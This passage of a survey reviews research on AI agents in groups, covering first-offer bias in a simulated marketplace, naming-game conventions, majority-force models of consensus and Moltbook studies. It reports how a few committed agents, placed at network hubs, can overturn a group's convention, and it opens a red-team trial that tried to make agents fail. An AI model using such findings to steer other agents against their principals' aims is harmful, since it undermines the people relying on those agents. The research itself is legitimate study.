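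The summary leaves out some detail that the histograms contain, so it differed from them in content as well as wording. To separate the effects of content and wording, Ezaki and colleagues froze 48 arrangements of agents and showed GPT each one in all three forms. Even the two histograms, which contained the same figures, led to different choices. On a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap), those choices differed by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.09 for repeated tests of the same description. Putting the summary numbers in a table or adding irrelevant text also changed the responses.

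It is therefore risky to assume that a new status page format is harmless when many agents read it. However, nobody has shown that wording alone can switch a running group between alignment and disorder. The agents had no goal, so alignment was neither a success nor a failure. The main results come from six starting arrangements followed for 100 steps.

### The first offer in Magentic Marketplace

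Agents that buy things also have to choose among options that other agents affect. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for restaurants or contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included every requested item and amenity, such as outdoor seating.

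When the search returned three good matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But as the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether order mattered. The leading models showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results, but every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. The researchers estimated that arriving first usually gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The least bias came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

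AI assistants that take the first offer they receive would reward sellers for speed. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after three. The assistants would choose the $12 meal, and the second restaurant would gain nothing by cutting its price again. It would do better to buy faster computers, as trading firms do. Sellers could then spend money on faster responses that don't benefit customers.

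The experiment did not show such a race, because the sellers could not invest in speed or learn from lost sales. The preference for first offers is also a habit of each buyer, which could be found by showing a buyer recorded offers, so it isn't emergent in itself. How much this preference harms customers is less clear. The businesses in the search-order test were identical, and if the competing offers were equally good too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. The researchers suspected that poor early offers helped explain why more search results hurt customers, but they did not isolate that cause.

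A marketplace could weaken the advantage of first offers by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides some evidence that many models can compare options presented this way. The test gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five small models nearly always took the first hotel listed, but the other 23 responded to the hotels' features, and nearly all of them were sensitive to price. Their preferences differed greatly. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini $393. The test measured the effect of position in a list rather than time of arrival, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding about first offers.

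Training may also help. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that, before training, pursued whichever buyer opened with a slightly higher bid. After training that rewarded better deals, it tested all three buyers before pursuing one. In one example, its share of the available gain rose from 1.5% to 85%. Because this agent was a seller, the result does not show that the same training would make Microsoft's buyers wait for later offers.

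Microsoft's market used invented customers and businesses, models from 2025 or earlier, and five runs of each experiment. It was static, so popular sellers didn't raise their prices or run out of stock. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents' choices of carrier affected prices, capacity and ratings. The agents agreed strongly on carriers on the first day, but whether they kept choosing the same carriers depended on the market's rules rather than on which models they used.

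## Conventions and consensus in groups of AI agents

A convention is a choice that members of a group make because the others make it, though another would have worked as well. Some tasks require agents to make the same choice, as when two programs have to write dates in one format, whereas agents competing for places on a server do badly if they all choose the same one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether AI agents can form conventions without a coordinator in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

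### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

The experiment used the naming game, which researchers had already tried in simulations and with human volunteers. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and played as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five meetings, with both players' letters and its own points.
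3. Both agents choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a group. An agent could gain only by matching its current partner, so nothing rewarded agreement across all 24 agents.

Matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally common for a while before one became dominant. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by round 15, while those on the older Llama 2 took longer. (The team's later work defines a round as one pairing per agent, so 24 pairings here.) Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

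Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's letter. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively. These two habits alone can't produce agreement. If both agents switch after a mismatch, they swap letters, so the group still has as many Qs and Ms as before. The balance can shift because agents also respond to their earlier meetings.

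### How evenly split agents came to favour one letter

When agents could choose only Q or M, those with no record yet picked each letter about half the time, but their groups did not choose the two letters equally often.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Groups settling on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
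| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from half. The Claude result is weak evidence of a group preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The other three results are far too uneven to be chance.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the imbalance in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third meeting. By then an agent has two results on record, and it responds differently to a record when the letters trade places:

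| Record of two meetings | Usual response | When that letter is M | When that letter is Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures, with a switch in between | Play the partner's last letter | 85% | 45% |
| A match, then a failure | Switch to the partner's letter | 94% | 84% |
| A failure, then a match | Repeat the matching letter | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches on the same letter | Repeat the matching letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

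The chance of playing M, averaged over these eight records, is 56%. More agents then play M, so M appears in more matches, and agents repeat letters that match. A forecast made at the second meeting would have wrongly picked Q, which was slightly ahead at that point.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) then studied much larger groups without querying a model at every step. For every possible record of five meetings, they measured the probability that a model would choose each of two words. They used these probabilities to simulate the agents. The study covered four models and 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his".

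In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had or created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference, as when single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those on GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

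Larger groups were more predictable. In one case, the share of GPT-4o groups settling on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, leaving the slight bias in the agents' responses to decide it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Either word may therefore win in trials with a few dozen agents, even when a full-scale group would always choose the same one.

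### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. They filled every agent's record with matches on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole group switch letters.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
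|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the group stayed in a mixed state. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M with no committed agents. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two-thirds of the group to overturn M. The Llama 3 figures are the least certain because they come from three runs with a shorter memory, while the other models had ten runs each.

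### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed both the points and the memory. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in August 2026. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, named k and z. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and prompted it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt did not mention agreement. The program also swapped the two names at random during the run to cancel any preference for one letter.

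The state of the group is m, the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. An even split gives 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion roughly followed one formula:

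```
P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]
```

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random regardless of what the others support, while one with a very large β always joins the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

Suppose 60% of a group supports the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. Two values of β lead in opposite directions:

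```
β = 0.8:   P(0.2) = ½ [tanh(0.16) + 1] = 0.579
β = 1.5:   P(0.2) = ½ [tanh(0.30) + 1] = 0.646
```

With β at 0.8, an agent that chooses again picks the leading opinion 57.9% of the time. That is less than the 60% who already support it, so the lead shrinks. With β at 1.5, the figure is 64.6%, and the lead grows. The next table repeats the calculation, assuming all agents choose again in each pass and their choices match the probabilities exactly.

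| Passes | Support for the leading opinion, β = 0.8 | Support for the leading opinion, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 53.2% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 92.9% |

When m is small, tanh(βm) is about βm, so each pass multiplies the lead by about β. A small lead can therefore grow into agreement only if β is above 1.

A β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but not necessarily a unanimous one. With β at 1.5, support levels off at about 93%. In a group that is almost unanimous, an agent breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Full agreement is easy to reach only if that number is below one:

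```
N × e^(−2β) < 1,   which means   β > ½ ln N
```

For 50 agents, β must exceed about 1.96. De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold through a fuller analysis of random fluctuations. When β is below this threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows exponentially with its size.

### The largest groups that agree

For most models, β fell as the list of opinions got longer, while the β needed for full agreement rises with group size. The critical group size is the size at which a model's β equals the β needed for full agreement.

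| Model | Critical group size | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested | Above 3.5 |

One simulation began with a group of 150 Llama 3 agents, and any group that failed to agree in time split in two. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to agree. One group that stopped splitting had 25 members, which fits the estimated limit of 30.

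Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, generally had larger critical sizes. The study compares these sizes with informal human groups of 150 to 300 people, and describes the best models as exceeding human scale. The comparison is loose because people in such groups maintain relationships, while these agents only read a list. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a news report on the study, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not as saying that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

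### Whether the limit lies in reading the list

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) proposed the simpler explanation that a model's critical size reflects how well it can detect a slight majority in a long list. Itkin put the original prompt to six models, most of them newer. By Itkin's account, they followed a three-to-one majority at every group size, and only their response to slight majorities weakened as the list grew. When Itkin then added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompt stating how many agents supported each opinion, the model's β stopped falling.

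De Marzo and colleagues had already checked whether the models had trouble counting. They gave the models sequences of two letters, mixed in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, and asked which letter was more frequent. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

| Model | 51 letters | 201 letters | 501 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5% | 79% | 75% |
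| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 79.5% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 90% | 93% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo counted better than GPT-4 Turbo at every length. Yet in 20 runs with 50 agents each, groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never agreed, while groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents always did. Counting skill therefore can't explain which models form a consensus.

One of Itkin's own checks also fits poorly with a reading limit as the only explanation. When the prompt asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o's answers did not get worse as the list grew. Itkin used this to show that a longer prompt did not cause the change, but it also means that GPT-4o could find the majority in a long list when asked to. It did so less reliably when asked which opinion it wanted to support.

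The data favour Itkin's broader point, that the critical size is not a fixed limit on a group, because adding one sentence removed the decline for GPT-4o. They don't support the narrower claim that the model was unable to read the list. The evidence for the broader point comes mainly from one model, since DeepSeek, the other model Itkin reports testing this way, had no decline to remove. Itkin also did not test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, which would show whether the counts themselves made the difference.

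The two sets of critical sizes are not comparable because they are defined differently. Itkin defined the critical size as the point where β falls to 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for unanimity. This size was about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, while Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek had no limit. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, so by the stricter definition its groups would easily reach full agreement only up to about 45 agents.

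### How network shape changes agreement

In all these experiments, any agent could meet or see any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) restricted who could meet whom in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks and had linked agents play the two-word naming game, using the stored responses from the group-size study. Each agent was linked to every other in the densest network and to exactly four others in the sparsest. A third network had hubs, with between four and 100 links per agent and an average of 8.6. A fourth was similar, but with links spread much more evenly among the agents. Because the researchers built these networks themselves, the dispute over whether the Internet has such hubs doesn't affect the results.

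Fewer links usually slowed agreement. With four links each, agents using the responses of Qwen's QwQ-32B took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as in the fully linked network, depending on the words. With 16 links each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same pattern, but Llama did not.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two involved GPT-4o. For "she" and "he", fully linked groups nearly always settled on "she", but every group of 100,000 agents with four links each settled on "he".

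In one case, fewer links made agreement possible. Fully linked Llama groups of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but with four links per agent they always did. When every agent got new neighbours before each meeting, the groups again never agreed, so agreement required repeated meetings with the same few neighbours.

The position of committed agents mattered even more. The table shows the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention in the network with hubs. The last column is roughly calculated from the number of links, since an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many meetings.

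| Where the committed agents were | Share of all agents | Share of places in meetings |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | About 16% |
| At random | 16% | About 16% |
| At the agents with the fewest links | 35% | About 17% |

The committed agents needed about the same presence in meetings wherever they were, and the fewest agents were needed to reach it at hubs. The same calculation for the more even network gives about 13% in all three cases.

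Results from fully linked groups can be a poor guide to how hard a convention is to overturn. In Phi-4 groups, replacing the favoured word took 29% of agents when the network was fully linked, but only 13%, placed at random, when each agent had four links. In Llama groups, the share needed rose from 24% to 31%. These results come from simulations with two words and a memory of five meetings, not from live models.

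### Interaction or preferences already in the model

Some of the agreement in these studies does not depend on interaction. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose A at its first meeting. This agreement is shared-model correlation, which fails the isolation condition in the test for emergence.

The agreement on Q or M counts as emergent. Agents with no record of other players split evenly between the letters, but whole groups settled on one letter, though the prompt never asked for group-wide agreement. M's tendency to win is a more mixed case. The model's uneven responses favoured M, and they can be measured by showing a single agent a written record, as Flint and colleagues did. But the agents' first choices did not reveal which letter would win. Finding that out took a simulation of the agents meeting one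 another, as Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires. The Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" are a still clearer case of emergence, because the agents had the same stored responses whether or not they reached agreement.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may simply have been repeating published research. They showed the rules of the naming game to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed to a rule in the simulation's code that discards an agent's other options after a match, which makes further matches on that letter more likely.

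The original team answered in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and every response said one player. Sticking with the first successful letter works well for two players, but in a group it can prevent agreement because different pairs get stuck on different letters. They added that a memorised rule of keeping a successful letter can't explain why a few committed agents could overturn a settled convention. The rule in the code also can't explain the preference for M, because it treats every letter alike.

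The objection weakens any claim that AI agents form conventions for the same reasons people do, but it has less force against emergence, which doesn't depend on where the agents learned their habits. Traffic jams, for example, are emergent even though drivers learn to brake from an instructor. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students, who have studied coordination games, are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome.

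A later study separated the majority force from a model's own preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of meaningful opinions and added a term, h, for the preference:

```
P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}
```

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if 95% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent chooses the second 96% of the time, so a majority can last even when it goes against the agents' preference. With a stronger preference, such as h = 0.4, the agent would choose the second only 88% of the time, and the majority would shrink.

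In groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the outcome for one pair of opinions but not for another. Evenly split groups choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first, but when 90% of agents started on the second, nearly all the groups stayed there. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" moved to renewable energy from every starting point. The study uses "collective misalignment" to mean a lasting majority against the agents' own preference, which is the opinion they would move to from an even split. The term doesn't depend on which opinion is right.

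Adding agents that never changed their opinion could also move a group. On the gender question, 35 such agents were enough to bring the 50 ordinary agents over to the side they would not have chosen from an even start, and the group stayed there after the 35 left. On the energy question, 225 such agents moved the group only while they were present. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the effect of the 35 could persist only through the list of opinions that each agent read before choosing.

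## AI agents on open platforms: Moltbook and live trials

Moltbook, a message board for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and thousands of people set up agents and sent them there. Unlike in laboratory studies of conventions, no researcher decides what each agent reads or whom it meets. Within days, news reports described agents founding a religion, debating their own consciousness and declaring humanity obsolete. The posts are public, so several research teams have been able to check how much of this came from agents affecting one another.

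### How Moltbook works

The site copies Reddit's format. An agent posts on a topic board, called a submolt, and other agents comment, reply to comments and vote up or down. The votes determine each post's score, which the feed can use for ranking, and count towards its author's running total, called karma. Agents can also subscribe to boards and follow one another.

Agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects a language model to tools and messaging services. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owner first installs an instruction file from Moltbook. The agent then wakes at regular intervals, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, and fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server. It looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

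Moltbook's operators can therefore change what most agents do by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the instructions in 41 archived snapshots from the site's first 40 days. New limits on posting rates and content took effect at once. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. A redesigned checklist in early March halved the number of daily posts. Changes in behaviour like these follow from the instructions, so they aren't emergent.

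### Eight months of posts

The largest dataset, from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, from Moltbook's opening to 6 October 2026. Moltbook had reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them. Activity peaked at nearly 124,000 agents a week during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten.

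De Marzo and colleagues left out 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded. These made up less than 1% of posts but held about 10 million comments, so the analysis covers only about half of the comments collected. They then compared Moltbook with earlier measurements of human platforms:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (exponent of the tail) | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
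| Subscribers per board (exponent of the tail) | 2.40 | 1.86 |
| Growth of direct replies with total comments (exponent) | 1.03 | About 1 |
| Growth of upvotes with total comments (exponent) | 0.79 | About 1 |
| Slowing of new comments with a post's age (exponent) | −1.23 | About −1 |

The first two rows describe heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few posts and boards get most of the attention. The higher exponents mean that very large discussions and boards are rarer than on Reddit. By the fitted curve, about one in 17 posts with at least 100 comments reaches 1,000, while Reddit's exponents imply between one in five and one in eight. A power law fitted comments per post during the launch period, but over the full eight months a lognormal curve, which falls off faster at the extreme end, fitted better.

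The last row shows how quickly posts lose attention. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's comment count grew in each half-hour. On Twitter, this growth rate is inversely proportional to age, so a ten-hour-old conversation grows a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old one. On Moltbook, it grows about a 17th as fast, based on the fitted exponent. The pattern was similar for posts from each month between February and August.

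Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in its upvotes. A post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook (an exponent of 0.79, since 10^0.79 = 6.2). Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the weak link between comments and votes to the checklist, which prompted agents to comment. That may explain why agents vote so little, but it doesn't explain the exponent. If agents were simply less inclined to upvote, every post would lose the same proportion of its votes and the exponent would stay at 1, as De Marzo and colleagues point out. The cause is still unknown, though De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes (only 0.31% of votes), authors' reputations, controversial content and the possibility that votes stop arriving before comments do.

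Discussions on Moltbook may grow differently from those on human forums, despite an apparent similarity. On both Moltbook and Reddit, discussions that are wide for their size tend to be shallow. The same relationship would appear if width and depth both grew with the square root of a discussion's size, as they do in a standard model of branching conversations. But on Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments is about 13 times as wide and only 1.3 times as deep. Most agents reply to the post itself, and chains of replies rarely go beyond seven levels. This analysis, like the one of posts' ages, leaves out posts with 100 or more comments, which are only 0.5% of posts but hold about 62% of comments.

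Estimates of how shallow the conversations are depend on which threads researchers count. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 86% of threads no comment received a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues put the figure at 13% for discussions with at least 25 comments. The typical thread in the first study had only two commenters, which leaves little room for nested replies, and the study's crawler missed some of them. The first study also found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3% of links between agents ran both ways, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other online communities.

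### Whether agents change one another

A busy board can show all these patterns even if no agent changes another's habits. Long posts, for example, attract more comments than short ones no matter who reads them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested directly for lasting influence, using about 290,000 posts from the launch to 8 February. Software converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the distance between two lists shows how much the posts differ in content.

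The first test asked whether agents learn from votes. The researchers took, for instance, ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and compared both sets with the agent's next ten posts:

```
progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts
         − change in distance from the high-scoring posts
```

Suppose the agent's distance from its high-scoring posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while its distance from the low-scoring ones rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Progress is then 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, which suggests that the agent is writing more of what others upvote. To see how much progress would appear by chance, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones.

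The second test measured whether commenting on a post affected what an agent wrote later. If commenting on a gardening post draws an agent towards gardening, its later posts should resemble that post more than its earlier ones did. Li and colleagues compared about 20 posts before each comment with 20 after it, and repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day. On average, agents' posts moved no closer to the posts they had commented on, and the results were similar for the random posts.

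No lasting leaders appeared either, as the agents that received the most attention changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

These results are good evidence against strong influence among the busiest agents in the first two weeks, but weaker evidence about the rest. An agent needed about 20 posts to enter the first test and 40 to enter the second, but *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that most authors wrote fewer than ten in the first 12 days. An agent would also count as uninfluenced if it answered another's post sensibly and then went back to its usual subjects.

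*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of influence in the first month's data. Agents tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, but the same would happen if agents' best-received posts tended to come early, when the site was busiest. Stronger evidence comes from the reaction to a flood of automated posts for creating and trading a token called mbc-20. These posts made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. On boards about other subjects, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 complained about it. Half of the boards that discussed the flood but received no token posts also had complaints. These agents were clearly reacting to what others had posted, though 305 complaints are very few among a million posts, and people may have prompted some of them.

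### Separating human prompts from automatic posts

An owner can tell an agent what to post at any time. During the site's first days, a flaw in its database also let outsiders post under any agent's name. Brach and colleagues cite a study that found activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people triggered many of the posts.

Another study, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the agents that people were prompting. Its method relies on the heartbeat. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person intervenes at odd moments. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length:

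| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5, 7.2 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Li treated ratios below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and ratios above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% fell into the first group, 55% into the second and 30% in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, including the religion Crustafarianism. None came from an agent with regular timing, and three came from agents with irregular timing. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions.

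The measure can misclassify an agent that wakes regularly but does not post every time. If the agent posts at random on a fraction p of its heartbeats, the ratio is √(1 − p), which is 0.95 for an agent that posts on one heartbeat in ten. Such an agent would have to post on at least three heartbeats in four to count as autonomous. Random skipping does not by itself push the ratio above 1, but switching the computer off at night or posting in bursts could. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study and found that 99 acted irregularly. Yet these agents were programs, since they typically acted less than four minutes apart, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

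Li had no sample of posts known to be human-prompted, and relied on a shutdown for confirmation. The site went offline on 31 January after the database flaw came to light, and owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 88% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also says in the same paper that regular agents resumed before human operators did, and that 48% of agents were regular over the first few days after the restart.

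The dates are uncertain too. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are 68 hours apart. By those times, the site was still offline on 2 February, when Li and colleagues counted 19,753 agents interacting in their study of influence. Any error in the restart time would change which agents count as the first to return.

Li also argues that themes which faded after the shutdown had depended on human effort. Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of posts to 0.18%, a factor of 2.9. But the phrase "my human", which agents could pick up from the instructions without any prompting, fell by a factor of 3.9. A theme's decline therefore can't show that it needed people to sustain it.

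The study is more convincing about one case of coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,000 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up nearly a third of the comments collected in the initial period. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to scripts run by a single operator. Accounts that follow one script act together without responding to one another, so their coordination fails the isolation condition in the test for emergence.

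The evidence therefore supports only a modest claim of emergence on Moltbook. The distribution of comments and the decline of attention are site-wide patterns whose exact shape nobody specified, but no one has shown how much either depends on agents reacting to one another. A feed that favours new posts would make old ones lose attention even if every agent chose at random. The complaints about token posts are reactions to other agents, though they are not yet a lasting norm. The timing evidence doesn't establish that people created the religion and the manifestos, but it gives no support to the claim that agents came up with them unprompted.

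### Copying on a public wiki

None of these studies could determine exactly what an agent could see when it wrote. A small public wiki, a website whose pages anyone can edit, provides a better record. Short-lived AI agents left notes for one another there in June 2026. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. The agents kept no memory between runs, and half of the usernames were active for two hours or less. The wiki had no index, so an agent found pages by guessing their names or reading the list of recent edits.

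The researchers reconstructed the last 100 lines of that list as they stood each time an agent chose a page. A page that took up a fifth of the lines was chosen by about a fifth of the agents adding to an existing page. The researchers then separated the effect of visibility from that of popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, one with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with one line. Among about equally visible pages, having more past authors made little difference once there were a few. In preferential attachment, by contrast, the advantage comes from accumulated popularity.

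Recent visibility can still produce hubs, because each edit puts a page back at the top of the list. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 lines at random:

| Authors on a page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
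| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The close fit doesn't prove that agents copied. Many of them received the same task at about the same time, so they may have gone to the same page because it dealt with that task. Choices of wording are less open to this objection. Some agents called the fourth round of a task "R4" and others "#4", and either would have served. If ρ is the share of "R4" among the examples already on a page, the chance that the next agent writes "R4" is roughly:

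```
P = a + (1 − a − b) × ρ
```

Here a is the chance that an agent writes "R4" when the page shows only "#4", and b is the chance that it writes "#4" when the page shows only "R4". With a at 0.05 and b at 0.04, an agent on a page where 80% of the examples are "R4" writes "R4" 78% of the time. For habits that models already have, such as how they capitalise words, a and b are larger and copying has less effect.

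When the page and the latest edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent, but forms varied from page to page. This pattern meets the test for emergence, since no instruction called for it and an agent writing alone would have had no examples to copy. It resembles the conventions formed in laboratory naming games, except that these agents coordinated through text left by others that had often stopped running. The logs record what each agent could have seen, not what it read, so the evidence for copying is still indirect.

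### Two smaller trials and an incident

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a much closer study of six OpenClaw agents. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory files, an email account and access to a group chat. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually asked for further instructions, though faults in the scheduling software may have contributed.

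The trial's best-known exchange began with a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner shut one down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then decided to try to produce a real loop.

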